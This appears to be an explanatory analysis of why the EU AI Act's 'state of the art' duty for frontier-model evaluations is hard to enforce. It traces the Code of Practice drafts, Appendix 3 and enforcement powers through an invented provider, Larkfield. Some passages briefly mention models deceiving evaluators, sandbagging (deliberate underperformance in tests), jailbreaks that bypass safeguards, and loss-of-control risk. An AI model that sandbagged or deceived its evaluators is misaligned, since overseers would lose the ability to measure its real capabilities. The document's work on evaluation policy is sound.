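# Why "best-in-class" and "state-of-the-art" evaluation rules for AI are hard to enforce, and what could replace them

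## What AI laws ask of model evaluations

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release, partly to learn whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. For years this was a matter of company policy, but the European Union has since made it a legal duty, and governments elsewhere have put similar expectations into guidance, strategies and draft bills. These texts usually name a kind of test without specifying how good it must be. The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes the required quality only as "state of the art". An early draft of the Code of Practice, the voluntary code by which companies can show that they meet the Act, used "best-in-class" instead. Whether a regulator can enforce such a duty depends on what a test must be compared with and on how the tests work.

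### Evaluation and elicitation

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) adopts a danger-focused definition, in which evaluations are empirical tests that give early warning as a model approaches a capability threshold and should trigger before the model reaches it. The paper distinguishes evaluation from risk assessment, which means deciding which harms are possible, how likely and severe they are, and how much of them an organisation will accept. Evaluation provides evidence of whether the failures occur and how often.

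The cheapest kind of evaluation to run is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for many years the usual benchmark of professional knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions, and evaluators often score it by looking at the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. Agent tasks are more demanding. A typical one is to fix a bug reported in a real software project. The model gets a goal and some tools and works through many steps, while software called a harness passes its commands to the tools and returns the results.

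In red-teaming, testers try to get the model to behave in harmful or forbidden ways. They have no fixed list of questions, so the results depend a good deal on who the testers are and how long they have. A human uplift study measures how much a model adds to what people can already do, typically by giving the same task to one group with the model and another without it. These studies are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring what legislators want to know.

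Any of these tests can produce a number that is too low. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability in a test, through better prompts, tools, more computing time, repeated attempts, or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a hacking exercise on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 20 per cent. A tester who allows ten attempts, and counts the exercise as solved if any of them works, will record about 89 per cent, since the chance of ten independent failures is 0.8 to the tenth power, or roughly 11 per cent. If a third tester withholds the command line that the exercise requires, the rate may drop to zero. A real attacker can usually try again, so the first and third results understate the danger, a fault called under-elicitation.

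Smaller choices also affect scores. El Filali and Bedar point out that a model can fail dramatically when the test uses a different prompt format from training, and that an agent's failure may be due to an ambiguous task or a broken harness. A score therefore reflects both the model and the test set-up, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell how much each contributed.

### The duty in the EU AI Act

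Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires certain providers (the companies that develop models and place them on the market) to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing, with the aim of identifying and mitigating systemic risks. Other points in the same paragraph cover risk assessment and mitigation, serious incident reporting, and cybersecurity.

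The duty covers only general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the Act classifies them. A model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities. Under the Act, authorities judge these capabilities with technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Authorities can also designate a model as belonging to the class.

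The quoted phrase contains two requirements that are in tension. A protocol becomes standardised when enough people have agreed on it and stopped changing it, but AI models improve every few months, so the state of the art consists largely of methods that nobody has had time to standardise. There is also no official protocol to fall back on. Schwab and colleagues, whose data run to 30 July 2026, found no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, requested by the European Commission, that gives those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

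This openness is partly due to the type of law. The AI Act is product-safety legislation, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, and it relies heavily on harmonised standards for operational detail. An open phrase in such a law does little harm when a standards body defines it, but this one came into force before a standard had done so.

El Filali and Bedar argue that regulators also hold back from detailed rules because evaluation is deeply technical, changes fast and depends on how each system is built, so a prescriptive text would be fragile and soon obsolete. This is their interpretation of regulators' motives, which legislators may not share. But the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), written by independent experts, gives much the same reason for its own approach. Under the heading "Future-Proof", it calls for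 a balance between concrete requirements and the flexibility to update rules as technology develops. It suggests, among other things, referring providers to sources that change over time, such as incident databases, consensus standards and guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools, but El Filali and Bedar observe that it likewise avoids prescribing what would count as sufficient evaluation. They also point out that when a binding law leaves this undefined, the burden of defining the duty falls on the companies subject to the law, at a time when evaluators still disagree about method.

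### "Best-in-class" against "state of the art"

The first draft of the Code, published on 14 November 2024, used "best-in-class" instead of the Act's phrase. Under Measure 10, providers would have ensured that "best-in-class evaluations" took place at the most appropriate times in a model's life, with methods ranging from question sets and benchmarks to red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations. Another clause required "a best-in-class level of capability elicitation", and gave as examples fine-tuning, prompt engineering, scaffolding (also called the harness), and computing and engineering budgets. The stated aim was to elicit a model's capabilities fully and minimise the risk of underestimating them. Evaluators would have had to test the model both in a system like those its users were likely to build and in one that revealed its maximum potential for systemic risk.

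The drafters understood the problem of under-elicitation but had no standard yet for judging it. Measure 10 gives no test for "best-in-class", and the open questions printed beside it include what might determine "whether an evaluation was thorough enough" and what the gold standard of scientific rigour should be.

As legal tests, "best-in-class" compares a provider with its peers, while "state of the art", in its ordinary sense, compares it with what the field knows how to do. Suppose that five companies all test for hacking ability with one attempt and no tools, while a university group has published a harness that triples the success rate. The most careful of the five is best in class, but all five fall short of the state of the art. If one company instead develops a far better method and keeps it secret, the other four immediately fall short of "best-in-class", even though nothing published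 could have warned them, while the state of the art stays the same if that means shared knowledge.

A legal duty based on a ranking has another defect. Only one member of a class can literally be the best, so every other provider would be in breach however well it tested. Reading "best" as "among the best" avoids this but requires a cut-off, which the European Commission draft did not contain. The problem is worse when the class is small, and the draft assumed a small number of such models and providers.

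"State of the art" avoids those problems but has others. Nobody keeps an authoritative list of what the field knows. A public method may still be unproven, and even a proven one may be too expensive to repeat for every release. The final Code of July 2025 uses "state of the art" and defines it, so the term's ordinary meaning is only a starting point for EU law.

### How rarely a law binds the company that built the model

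The EU's approach is unusual in having legal force. Schwab and colleagues mapped the provisions on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen countries and territories, none of which hosts a frontier developer. The sample excludes China and the United States, including US state laws. The team counted 136 provisions on evaluation or verification across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six of these provisions are in binding law, and four of those six require someone to carry out an evaluation. Two of the four, Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act on AI, apply to the entity that built the model. The other two cover a conformity assessment that the AI Office itself performs and audits of the AI that Brazilian courts use.

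Of the 136 provisions, 90 involve self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some overlap where a text offers the choice. Safety testing is the most common type of test, appearing in 21 provisions, while human uplift testing appears in only two, one of them in the EU Code. In the great majority of provisions, the drafters named a type of test but did not specify the benchmark, the threshold or the condition for failure. Vague wording is therefore the norm, and the EU stands out mainly because it attached a legal duty to it.

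The counts should be read with some caution. The survey is a working paper with a deliberately chosen sample, and it does not claim to represent other countries. It records one entry per section of a text, so a high count shows dense drafting rather than strong obligations. Its categories are also based partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU's coverage look better than it is.

Korea's place on the short list is doubtful. The abstract of the same paper states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, which contradicts the count in the body. The wording of the Korean act supports the abstract. In the English table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", and the word "obligation" appears only in the titles of the next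 two articles, on transparency and safety. According to Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, a summary by the Korean law firm Lee & Ko, Article 30 says that businesses offering products or services that use high-impact AI should "endeavor to obtain" verification and certification beforehand.

Article 55(1)(a) requires an EU provider to perform an evaluation, whereas a Korean business must only try to obtain a certificate. The EU duty depends on a model's capabilities, while the Korean one depends on whether a system is used in certain areas. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the opening articles, lists areas such as medical devices, loan assessments and the grading of schoolchildren. On an ordinary reading of "endeavor", a company that applied for certification and failed to get it would have complied. Chambers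 also does not include failure to seek certification in its list of violations that are grounds for a ministry investigation.

The article applies to model builders only because Korean legislators did not distinguish them from the firms that use their systems. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, explains that the act, fully in force since 22 January 2026, regulates both under a single category, "AI Business Operator". Park also reports that in 2025 the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, asked the Korean government not to require external certification or verification.

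Article 32 comes closer to the EU's regime. It applies to systems above a threshold of training computation and requires businesses to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, run a risk-management system, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. But these duties correspond to the AI Act's separate clause on assessing and mitigating risk, and Lee & Ko mentions no particular test or level of quality in its account of the article. Among the twenty jurisdictions, then, only the EU clearly binds a developer to evaluate its model, and the required quality of that evaluation depends on the words "state of the art".

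### Rules and standards

The legal distinction between rules and standards helps explain what terms like "best-in-class" and "state-of-the-art" do. A rule fixes the test of compliance in advance, such as "do not drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour". A standard states an aim, such as "drive with reasonable care", and leaves an official or a court to judge afterwards whether the conduct met it. Technical standards, such as harmonised standards, are different, and one that names an exact test and a pass mark works as a rule. Legal scholars have long studied the choice between rules and standards, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a chapter on the regulation of frontier AI, cites Louis Kaplow's 1992 economic analysis of it. The chapter treats the choice as a matter of degree, asking how specific each requirement should be in legislation, in regulation and in voluntary standards, and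 finds little academic discussion of the answer for frontier AI.

The AI Act contains both rules and standards. The threshold of 10^25 operations works as a rule, because a provider can estimate its training computation and compare it with that number. Article 55(1)(a) is a standard. If it were written as a rule, it might require a provider to run forty named tasks in a named harness, with ten attempts at each, and report the share solved. An inspector could then check the provider's log against those requirements. Under the present wording, someone has to establish what the field knew on the day of the test and then show that the provider's method fell short of it.

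Under the rule, a provider knows what it must do, but it can do only what the text requires even after the forty tasks have become too easy to reveal anything. The standard requires more as researchers learn more, but a conscientious provider cannot be sure it has done enough, and a careless one has plenty of room to argue that it has.

Most real requirements mix the two. The Code's drafters planned a hierarchy, with general measures at the top and specific performance indicators at the bottom. They wanted the specific layers to be hard to circumvent, for instance by avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics. The first draft already included some numbers. Providers would repeat the relevant evaluations at least every six months while a model was in use, and would collect evidence at regular points in training, for example at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted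 for better algorithms). An inspector can easily check whether evaluations happened every six months, but the draft's only standard for their quality was "best-in-class".

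## How the EU Code of Practice defines the state of the art

The Code went through three drafts before the final version, and at each step the drafters changed either the term for evaluation quality or the way it would be measured. The first draft, of November 2024, required "best-in-class" evaluations. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". In between, the drafters tried to define the phrase numerically, then dropped the numbers.

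### The second draft's definitions

The drafters left "best-in-class" undefined. In its survey *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office asked participants to propose a key performance indicator for best-in-class evaluations. Such an indicator is a quantity with a target that shows whether a company is keeping its commitment. Participants had two weeks to respond and 500 characters for each answer.

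The European Commission (2025) dates the second draft to 19 December 2024, five weeks after the first. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) defined the Act's phrase "state of the art". For evaluations, it meant methods that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would accept as among the best indicators of a model's capabilities, propensities or effects. The definition excluded saturated benchmarks, on which leading models score too high for the results to distinguish them, and any method that the AI Office had listed as insufficiently rigorous. Providers would review their evaluations at least every six months and update or retire those that no longer worked. Small companies could concentrate on running existing tests, while large ones also had to try to improve on public methods.

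Relying on the opinion of a majority of AI safety researchers has drawbacks. The drafters did not specify who counts as one, and some of them work for the providers. They also cannot assess methods that companies keep secret, which the definition expressly covered. Still, this was the only one of the four versions that measured quality by the opinion of a group wider than the regulated companies. A regulator could have gathered evidence of that opinion, for instance by polling everyone who had recently published on model evaluation. The exclusion of saturated benchmarks would have been even easier to apply, because anyone can look up the scores of leading models.

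For elicitation, the second draft used another test. A provider reached the state of the art if its combination of techniques matched the best-known combination for its own model or comparable ones. A single counterexample could therefore show that a provider had fallen short. Suppose a provider gives its model a web browser and one attempt at each task, while a published study of a similar model used a browser, fine-tuning and twenty attempts and got much higher scores. The regulator could point to the study and ask for a rerun. The test is demanding because providers must keep up with every relevant paper, and a combination that works well for hacking tasks may be useless for biology. The draft defined safety mitigations as state of the art if they best reflected the findings of research, technology and experience. It therefore used the phrase in three senses within ten pages, though each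 suited its purpose.

### The attempt to put numbers on it

The drafters also proposed targets, in the form of sixteen indicators for the commitment on collecting evidence and two more for how often providers would re-run their evaluations. The chairs described the indicators as preliminary and asked for comments. The table lists those most directly related to the quality of evaluations, with the nearest duty in the final Code.

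| Indicator in the second draft | Target | Nearest duty in the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations re-run every six months | 100% for the highest risk tier, 50% for lower tiers | An updated report every six months for the provider's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Share of evaluations "considered state-of-the-art" | 80% for the highest tier, 50% for lower tiers | Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art"; no percentage |
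| Share of evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% | Both kinds of validity for all evaluations in a full assessment |
| Share of highest-tier evaluations that have been reproduced | 50% | Results must be reproducible; an actual reproduction is one way to show it |
| Share of evaluations that report uncertainty | 100% | No direct counterpart; statistical significance appears as an example of good method |
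| Share of evaluations that outsiders can readily run themselves | 25%, or 0% for small companies | No separate duty |
| Engineering hours spent on elicitation, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% for the highest tier, 33% for lower tiers | "Adequate" engineering budgets |
| Share of research hours spent on exploratory safety research | 10%, or 0% for small companies and purely open-source providers | Open-ended testing, with no minimum share |

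Samwald and colleagues kept none of the percentages. They kept the six-month interval but applied it to updates of the provider's report to the AI Office. A provider can skip an update if, for example, its model has not changed or it will release a more capable one within a month.

The 80 per cent target would have been a poor measure of quality. Someone would still have had to make the difficult decision about which evaluations were state of the art. Providers could also have manipulated the score easily. A provider that reported ten evaluations, six of them state of the art, would score 60 per cent and miss the target. If it left three of the weak ones out of its report, it would score six out of seven, or about 86 per cent, and pass without running any new tests. The target would also have discouraged providers from reporting cheap exploratory tests, which sometimes reveal something unexpected.

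The target for engineering hours was more original. An inspector could have checked it from time sheets, without judging the science, and it would have risen with a company's resources without any amendment to the Code. It also addressed a real cause of under-elicitation, which is that companies put more effort into making a model perform well in a product than in a safety test. But hours measure effort, not skill, and the target depended on how a company divided its work into projects. If the largest project takes 20,000 hours, the target of 75 per cent is 15,000. If the company splits the same work into four projects of 5,000 hours each, the target falls to 3,750. The wording also left unclear whether the target applied to each evaluation or to all of them together. With four evaluations, the total could be 15,000 hours or 60,000.

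Of the indicators the drafters dropped, reporting uncertainty is the hardest to fault as costly or vague. It costs little once a provider has run a test properly, and an inspector can check for the error ranges just by reading the report.

### Why the targets disappeared

The third draft came out on 11 March 2025 (CADE, *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues wrote in the drafting plan of *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had removed all the indicators and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They told readers not to expect indicators in the final Code either, and gave no reason there. The commitment on risk analysis still called for "state-of-the-art model evaluations" and a "rigorous analysis", but the draft now set no target for either.

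The drafters had received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Many respondents found the first draft too vague, according to the explanatory notes in the second. The drafters wrote that most changes to the section on evidence answered requests to clarify terms such as "scientific rigour" and "state-of-the-art model evaluations". Some respondents also wanted more detail about which safety mitigations the Code required. The numbers in the second draft were partly a response to such complaints, so a respondent who had asked for precision could fairly regard the third draft as a dilution.

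There is a serious case against fixed evaluation targets, and the drafters had already made part of it. In the notes on mitigations, they argued that a fixed list might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive", and that rules based on outcomes would probably work better. The same argument applies to evaluations, since a target written in December 2024 would have turned practices that researchers were still trying out into compliance requirements. Documenting each indicator also takes staff time, often from the people who would otherwise run the evaluations. The drafters recognised this burden on small companies and set several of the targets for those companies at zero.

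The objection is persuasive against targets such as the one for forecasting. Under that target, 10 per cent of evaluations would have allowed some prediction of future capabilities, and nobody had much experience of making such predictions well. The objection is much weaker against error ranges, which scientists in other fields have reported for generations.

When the third draft appeared, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, called the Code a crucial mechanism. She compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards without certifying each vehicle model that uses them. Her comparison supports testing the model itself as well as the products that use it. But regulators can rely on engine tests because engineers have agreed how to run them, and by March 2025 the drafters had moved away from specifying comparable tests for AI models.

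### The glossary

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025. CSET describes the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test frontier models. The final version replaces the second draft's separate definitions with a single glossary, in which three terms build on one another.

The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best for assessing and mitigating those risks at a given time. It reserves "state of the art" for what lies at the "forefront" of research, governance and technology in the field and is more advanced than best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative than either.

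Whether a duty says "appropriate" or "state of the art" therefore makes a large difference. The Code requires "appropriate" monitoring of a model after its release, so a provider can meet that duty with methods that its competitors also consider best, as long as they serve the purpose. For evaluations, Measure 3.2 requires "at least" the state of the art, which by definition lies beyond those methods. It also requires the methods to be "appropriate" for the model and the risk. It makes most sense to read "state of the art" as a requirement about quality and "appropriate" as one about fit, so that the weaker term does not cancel the stronger one.

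The definition of best practice makes the baseline depend on the companies that the Code regulates. There are few of these companies, and the glossary does not specify how many must accept a method or how to find out how many do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests one approach. It compares the third draft's safety measures with the commitments and practices of leading AI companies, using excerpts from the companies' public documents. This kind of comparison can show what companies claim to do, but public documents may omit details such as how many attempts a model had at each task.

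The circularity is only partial, because the companies do not control the upper level. If they all agreed that one attempt per task was good enough, that would become best practice, but a university group with a better method would still be at the forefront of research. However, the state of the art must go beyond best practice, so anyone who wants to show that a method belongs to it must first establish what the companies accept. The best evidence of that is in the companies' own files.

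Taken literally, the definitions also mean that a method can stop being state of the art because it has spread. The university group's harness, which triples the success rate at hacking tasks, goes beyond best practice as long as no provider has adopted it, so it is plausibly state of the art. Once every provider accepts it as the best method available, it becomes best practice, and the state of the art must be something better. The providers would then have to use a better method even if nobody has invented one.

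The glossary also doesn't specify who decides what counts as the state of the art. The second draft referred to the majority of researchers, which at least offered a way to settle disagreements. If one respected group now argues that fine-tuning reveals most about a model and another favours a longer search with many attempts, the word "forefront" gives no way to choose between them. It is also less clear whether secret methods count. The second draft expressly included internal methods, whereas the final definition refers only to relevant research, governance and technology. If that covered a competitor's unpublished harness, a provider could fall short of a standard it had no means of knowing. The wording may be thin partly because the same definition applies to company risk frameworks, risk modelling and tools for tracing a model's outputs, as well as to evaluations.

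The words "at least" add a further difficulty. The Code places the state of the art beyond what the leading companies accept as best, and "at least" makes it the minimum for all of them. The ranking problem of "best-in-class" does not return, because several companies can be at the forefront together.

### How the recitals soften the definitions

The best reply to these objections is in the Code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation. In recital (a), the signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. This makes the duty more reasonable for models that plainly lack a dangerous ability. If a model fails elementary programming exercises even with fine-tuning and good tools, its provider has little reason to build an elaborate simulation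 of an attack on a company network.

The exception is narrower than it looks, because a low score rules out a risk only if the test would have revealed the ability had it been there. A provider therefore needs good elicitation before it can justify a simple test. The exception also appears in a recital but not in Measure 3.2, so a provider relying on it must use the recital to qualify a commitment that contains no exception.

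In recital (f), Samwald and colleagues call for others to recognise a provider's innovation as an advance in the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate that it achieves equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently. This partly answers the complaint about burden, since a more efficient method can qualify. It also weakens the idea that the forefront is always the most elaborate method. To demonstrate equal outcomes, though, the provider would normally have to run both methods side by side at least once, and someone would still have to accept the comparison.

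Recital (i) is the most useful of the three. It calls for purposive interpretation, which means reading every commitment in light of its objective, to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This avoids the odd result about methods that spread, because a harness that reveals more than any other known method serves that objective just as well after all providers have adopted it, and no sensible official would demand a better method that does not exist. On this reading, a provider must use methods that give evidence about the risk as good as the field can offer, and any number of providers can do this at once.

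That is a coherent duty and probably what the drafters meant. But it doesn't specify how much testing is enough, and two people can agree on the purpose of a test and disagree about whether ten attempts are sufficient. Recital (i) also requires readers to interpret the chapter together with any guidance from the AI Office, which the Office could use to exclude particular methods, as the second draft would have allowed it to do. Without such guidance, the provider is the first to judge what is enough. Under Measure 10.1, if it relies on a best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method to comply with the chapter, it must keep a record of why it chose that method.

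### What an inspector could check in Appendix 3

Appendix 3 of the Code sets out its detailed duties on evaluation, some of which can be checked much more precisely than others. The appendix applies to the full risk assessment that a provider must complete before it places a model on the market, and again when something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Between full assessments, the provider may run lighter tests, such as automated ones, that need not meet the appendix's requirements.

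The first duty is scientific and technical rigour, which Samwald and colleagues divide into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are "as accurate as scientifically possible" within the test setting. The Code gives examples of how a provider may show this, such as using large samples, repeating runs under different conditions, keeping test data out of training, or closely inspecting what the model did, but it requires none of these in particular. External validity means the results are a usable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. An inspector can check whether the provider has documented how its simulated company network differs from a real one, but must use judgement to decide whether the simulation is close enough.

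Reproducibility is the easiest of the three to verify. With the provider's code, data and settings, the AI Office could rerun the test and compare the results. But a poor test can also be reproducible, since a model given only one attempt and no tools will get much the same low score each time.

The second duty concerns elicitation. Providers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk of deception by the model, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). The appendix mentions the usual techniques, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and sets two minimum requirements.

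One open duty is to match the elicitation capabilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario. This is the most important open duty in the appendix, because the provider writes the scenarios itself. A provider that imagines a lone amateur can justify a much weaker test than one that imagines a well-funded criminal group, and the Code requires only that the number and detail of the scenarios be "appropriate".

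The Code does describe an attacker precisely for a separate duty, protecting models from theft. Its glossary defines "non-state external threats" as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation, and who already have major infrastructure for attacks but no access to the target. A similar description for evaluations would have given evaluators a budget and team size to match. A single profile would not suit every scenario, since someone trying to make a biological weapon needs different skills, but the Code could have included one for each of the four risks that every provider must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

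The other minimum requirement is that the test setup match the model's expected use, for example by having an equivalent harness and tools. This is much easier to check. If a company sells a coding agent that can run commands and keep notes but tested the underlying model only in a chat window, an inspector can find the mismatch by comparing the product with the test records. The requirement also covers uses the provider is planning or considering, and known uses of similar models unless the provider can rule them out for its own model.

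When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, a provider must also allow a safety margin for uncertainties, including the possibility that elicitation was too weak. The size of the margin must be "appropriate", which under the Code's glossary can mean whatever margin providers themselves accept as best practice.

The third duty is to test how well safety mitigations work, including under attack. An inspector could check whether evaluators tried to remove the mitigations by fine-tuning or bypass them with jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model ignore its restrictions). Whether they tried hard enough is again a matter of judgment, because the appendix requires a "breadth and depth appropriate" to how much the provider relies on the mitigations.

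Most of the requirements that can be checked are in the fourth part, on staff and resources. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Indicative qualifications include a doctorate or equivalent research experience, experience developing a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, and three years of work in a directly relevant field. An inspector could compare these with the evaluators' CVs. But they are only indicative, and a highly qualified team can still run a weak test if its managers give it little time.

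The appendix therefore also covers time, giving "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Because this is an example, a provider that allowed ten days would not automatically be in breach, but it could be asked to explain why it allowed fewer than 20. This is the closest Appendix 3 comes to the second draft's numerical targets.

Evaluators must also have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score close to zero on questions it could answer. An inspector can check from the records which version the evaluators used. The appendix gives the example of a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals, but adds "if it exists". A provider that has never made one can therefore comply by testing the least restricted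 version it has, even if that version still refuses some questions. The Code requires deeper access, such as to the model's internal activations, only "as appropriate".

Budgets for computing, staff and engineering must be "adequate". According to the appendix, this includes enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. An inspector could ask for evidence that someone looked for such faults. But showing that a budget was too small is much harder without a figure like the one for engineering hours in the second draft.

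The last part of the appendix also requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already assessed as safe or the provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

A provider's assessment can also become outdated after release. Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. One example from Samwald and colleagues is a development that materially improves the state of the art in evaluation methods. The provider should make the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. A provider that pays little attention to new research will become aware of them later than one that follows it closely. The six-monthly update may not make up for this delay, because the provider can skip it if the model has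 not changed.

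## What a regulator must prove to show a breach

Larkfield, an invented provider, places a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market in October 2026. To test whether the model could help with cyberattacks, Larkfield ran a public benchmark of 200 items once, with one prompt and the safeguards switched on. The model solved 44 items, or 22 per cent, and the company reported a "state-of-the-art evaluation". Most specialists would call this a poor test. But to fine Larkfield, the European Commission would have to find out what the company ran, establish what the state of the art was at the time, show that the test fell short of it, show that the company was at least negligent, and defend the decision in court.

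### The powers and their use so far

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, in the Commission's online edition of the amended Act, set out its powers. The Commission can request a provider's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission can also request corrective measures, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore EUR 15 million for a company with a turnover below EUR 500 million, and EUR 600 million for one with a turnover of EUR 20 billion.

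Read literally, the Commission's corrective powers under Article 93 do not allow it simply to order Larkfield to run a better test. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but the provision omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. The Commission can also request mitigation measures if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, or it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission could argue that the power to withdraw a model includes the milder power to keep it off the market until the provider has tested it properly. Larkfield would reply that the legislature named Articles 53 and 54 and left out Article 55. In practice, Larkfield might run the new test anyway to avoid a fine.

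The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers, on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and that a second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. It is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, but Mondaq's more detailed account gives that number for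 the requests about copyright and training data.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, the rules for AI systems do not require recipients to answer a simple request. Article 91, however, requires model providers to supply the information the Commission requests.

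The Commission has also warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said this on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No account up to 2 December 2026 reports a fine or a finding that a provider's evaluation fell short of the state of the art.

### What signing the Code changes

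Under Article 55(2) of the Act, in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Only the harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which means that the law treats the provider as compliant until someone proves otherwise, though some commentators write that following the Code of Practice does so too. Article 53(4) has the same structure for the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117* also refers only to reliance. The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

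The Code's official approval does not change this. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025, according to Latham & Watkins. They assessed whether the Code covers the Act's obligations, not whether any particular signatory keeps its commitments.

Until July 2026, the Commission could also have approved a code and given it "general validity within the Union" (old wording, preserved at ai-act-law.eu). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, removed that power. Under the current *Article 56*, the Commission assesses codes and publishes the result. It can still adopt its own common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but it can no longer extend the Code to companies that have not signed.

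Signing the Code still has practical effects. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider that opts out of a chapter can no longer rely on the Code to help show that it meets the corresponding duties. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

If Larkfield had signed the Code, the Commission could argue from a more precise text, which requires evaluators to have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. Larkfield would struggle to explain why it tested only with safeguards on. But Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act, and the Code is not part of the Act. The Commission could use the broken commitment as evidence, but would still have to show a breach of Article 55.

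If Larkfield had not signed the Code, Article 55(2) would require it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". It would have to explain first how it complies, but it could also reject the Code's definition of the state of the art and argue for a more lenient one.

### Finding out what the provider ran

At the start of the case, Larkfield holds almost all the evidence. Its public report contains a score and a flattering description. The Commission needs the exact model version, the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools, the safeguard settings and above all the model's raw answers. Suppose the answers show that the model refused 120 of the 200 items and solved 44, or 55 per cent, of the 80 it attempted. The refused items may have been harder, so 55 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the model's ability either. But the answers would show that refusals explain much of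 the low score.

A good request has to be specific. If the AI Office asks Larkfield to describe its evaluation methods, a paragraph of general prose may be enough. If it asks for the log of every run, Larkfield must hand over the logs or admit that it has none.

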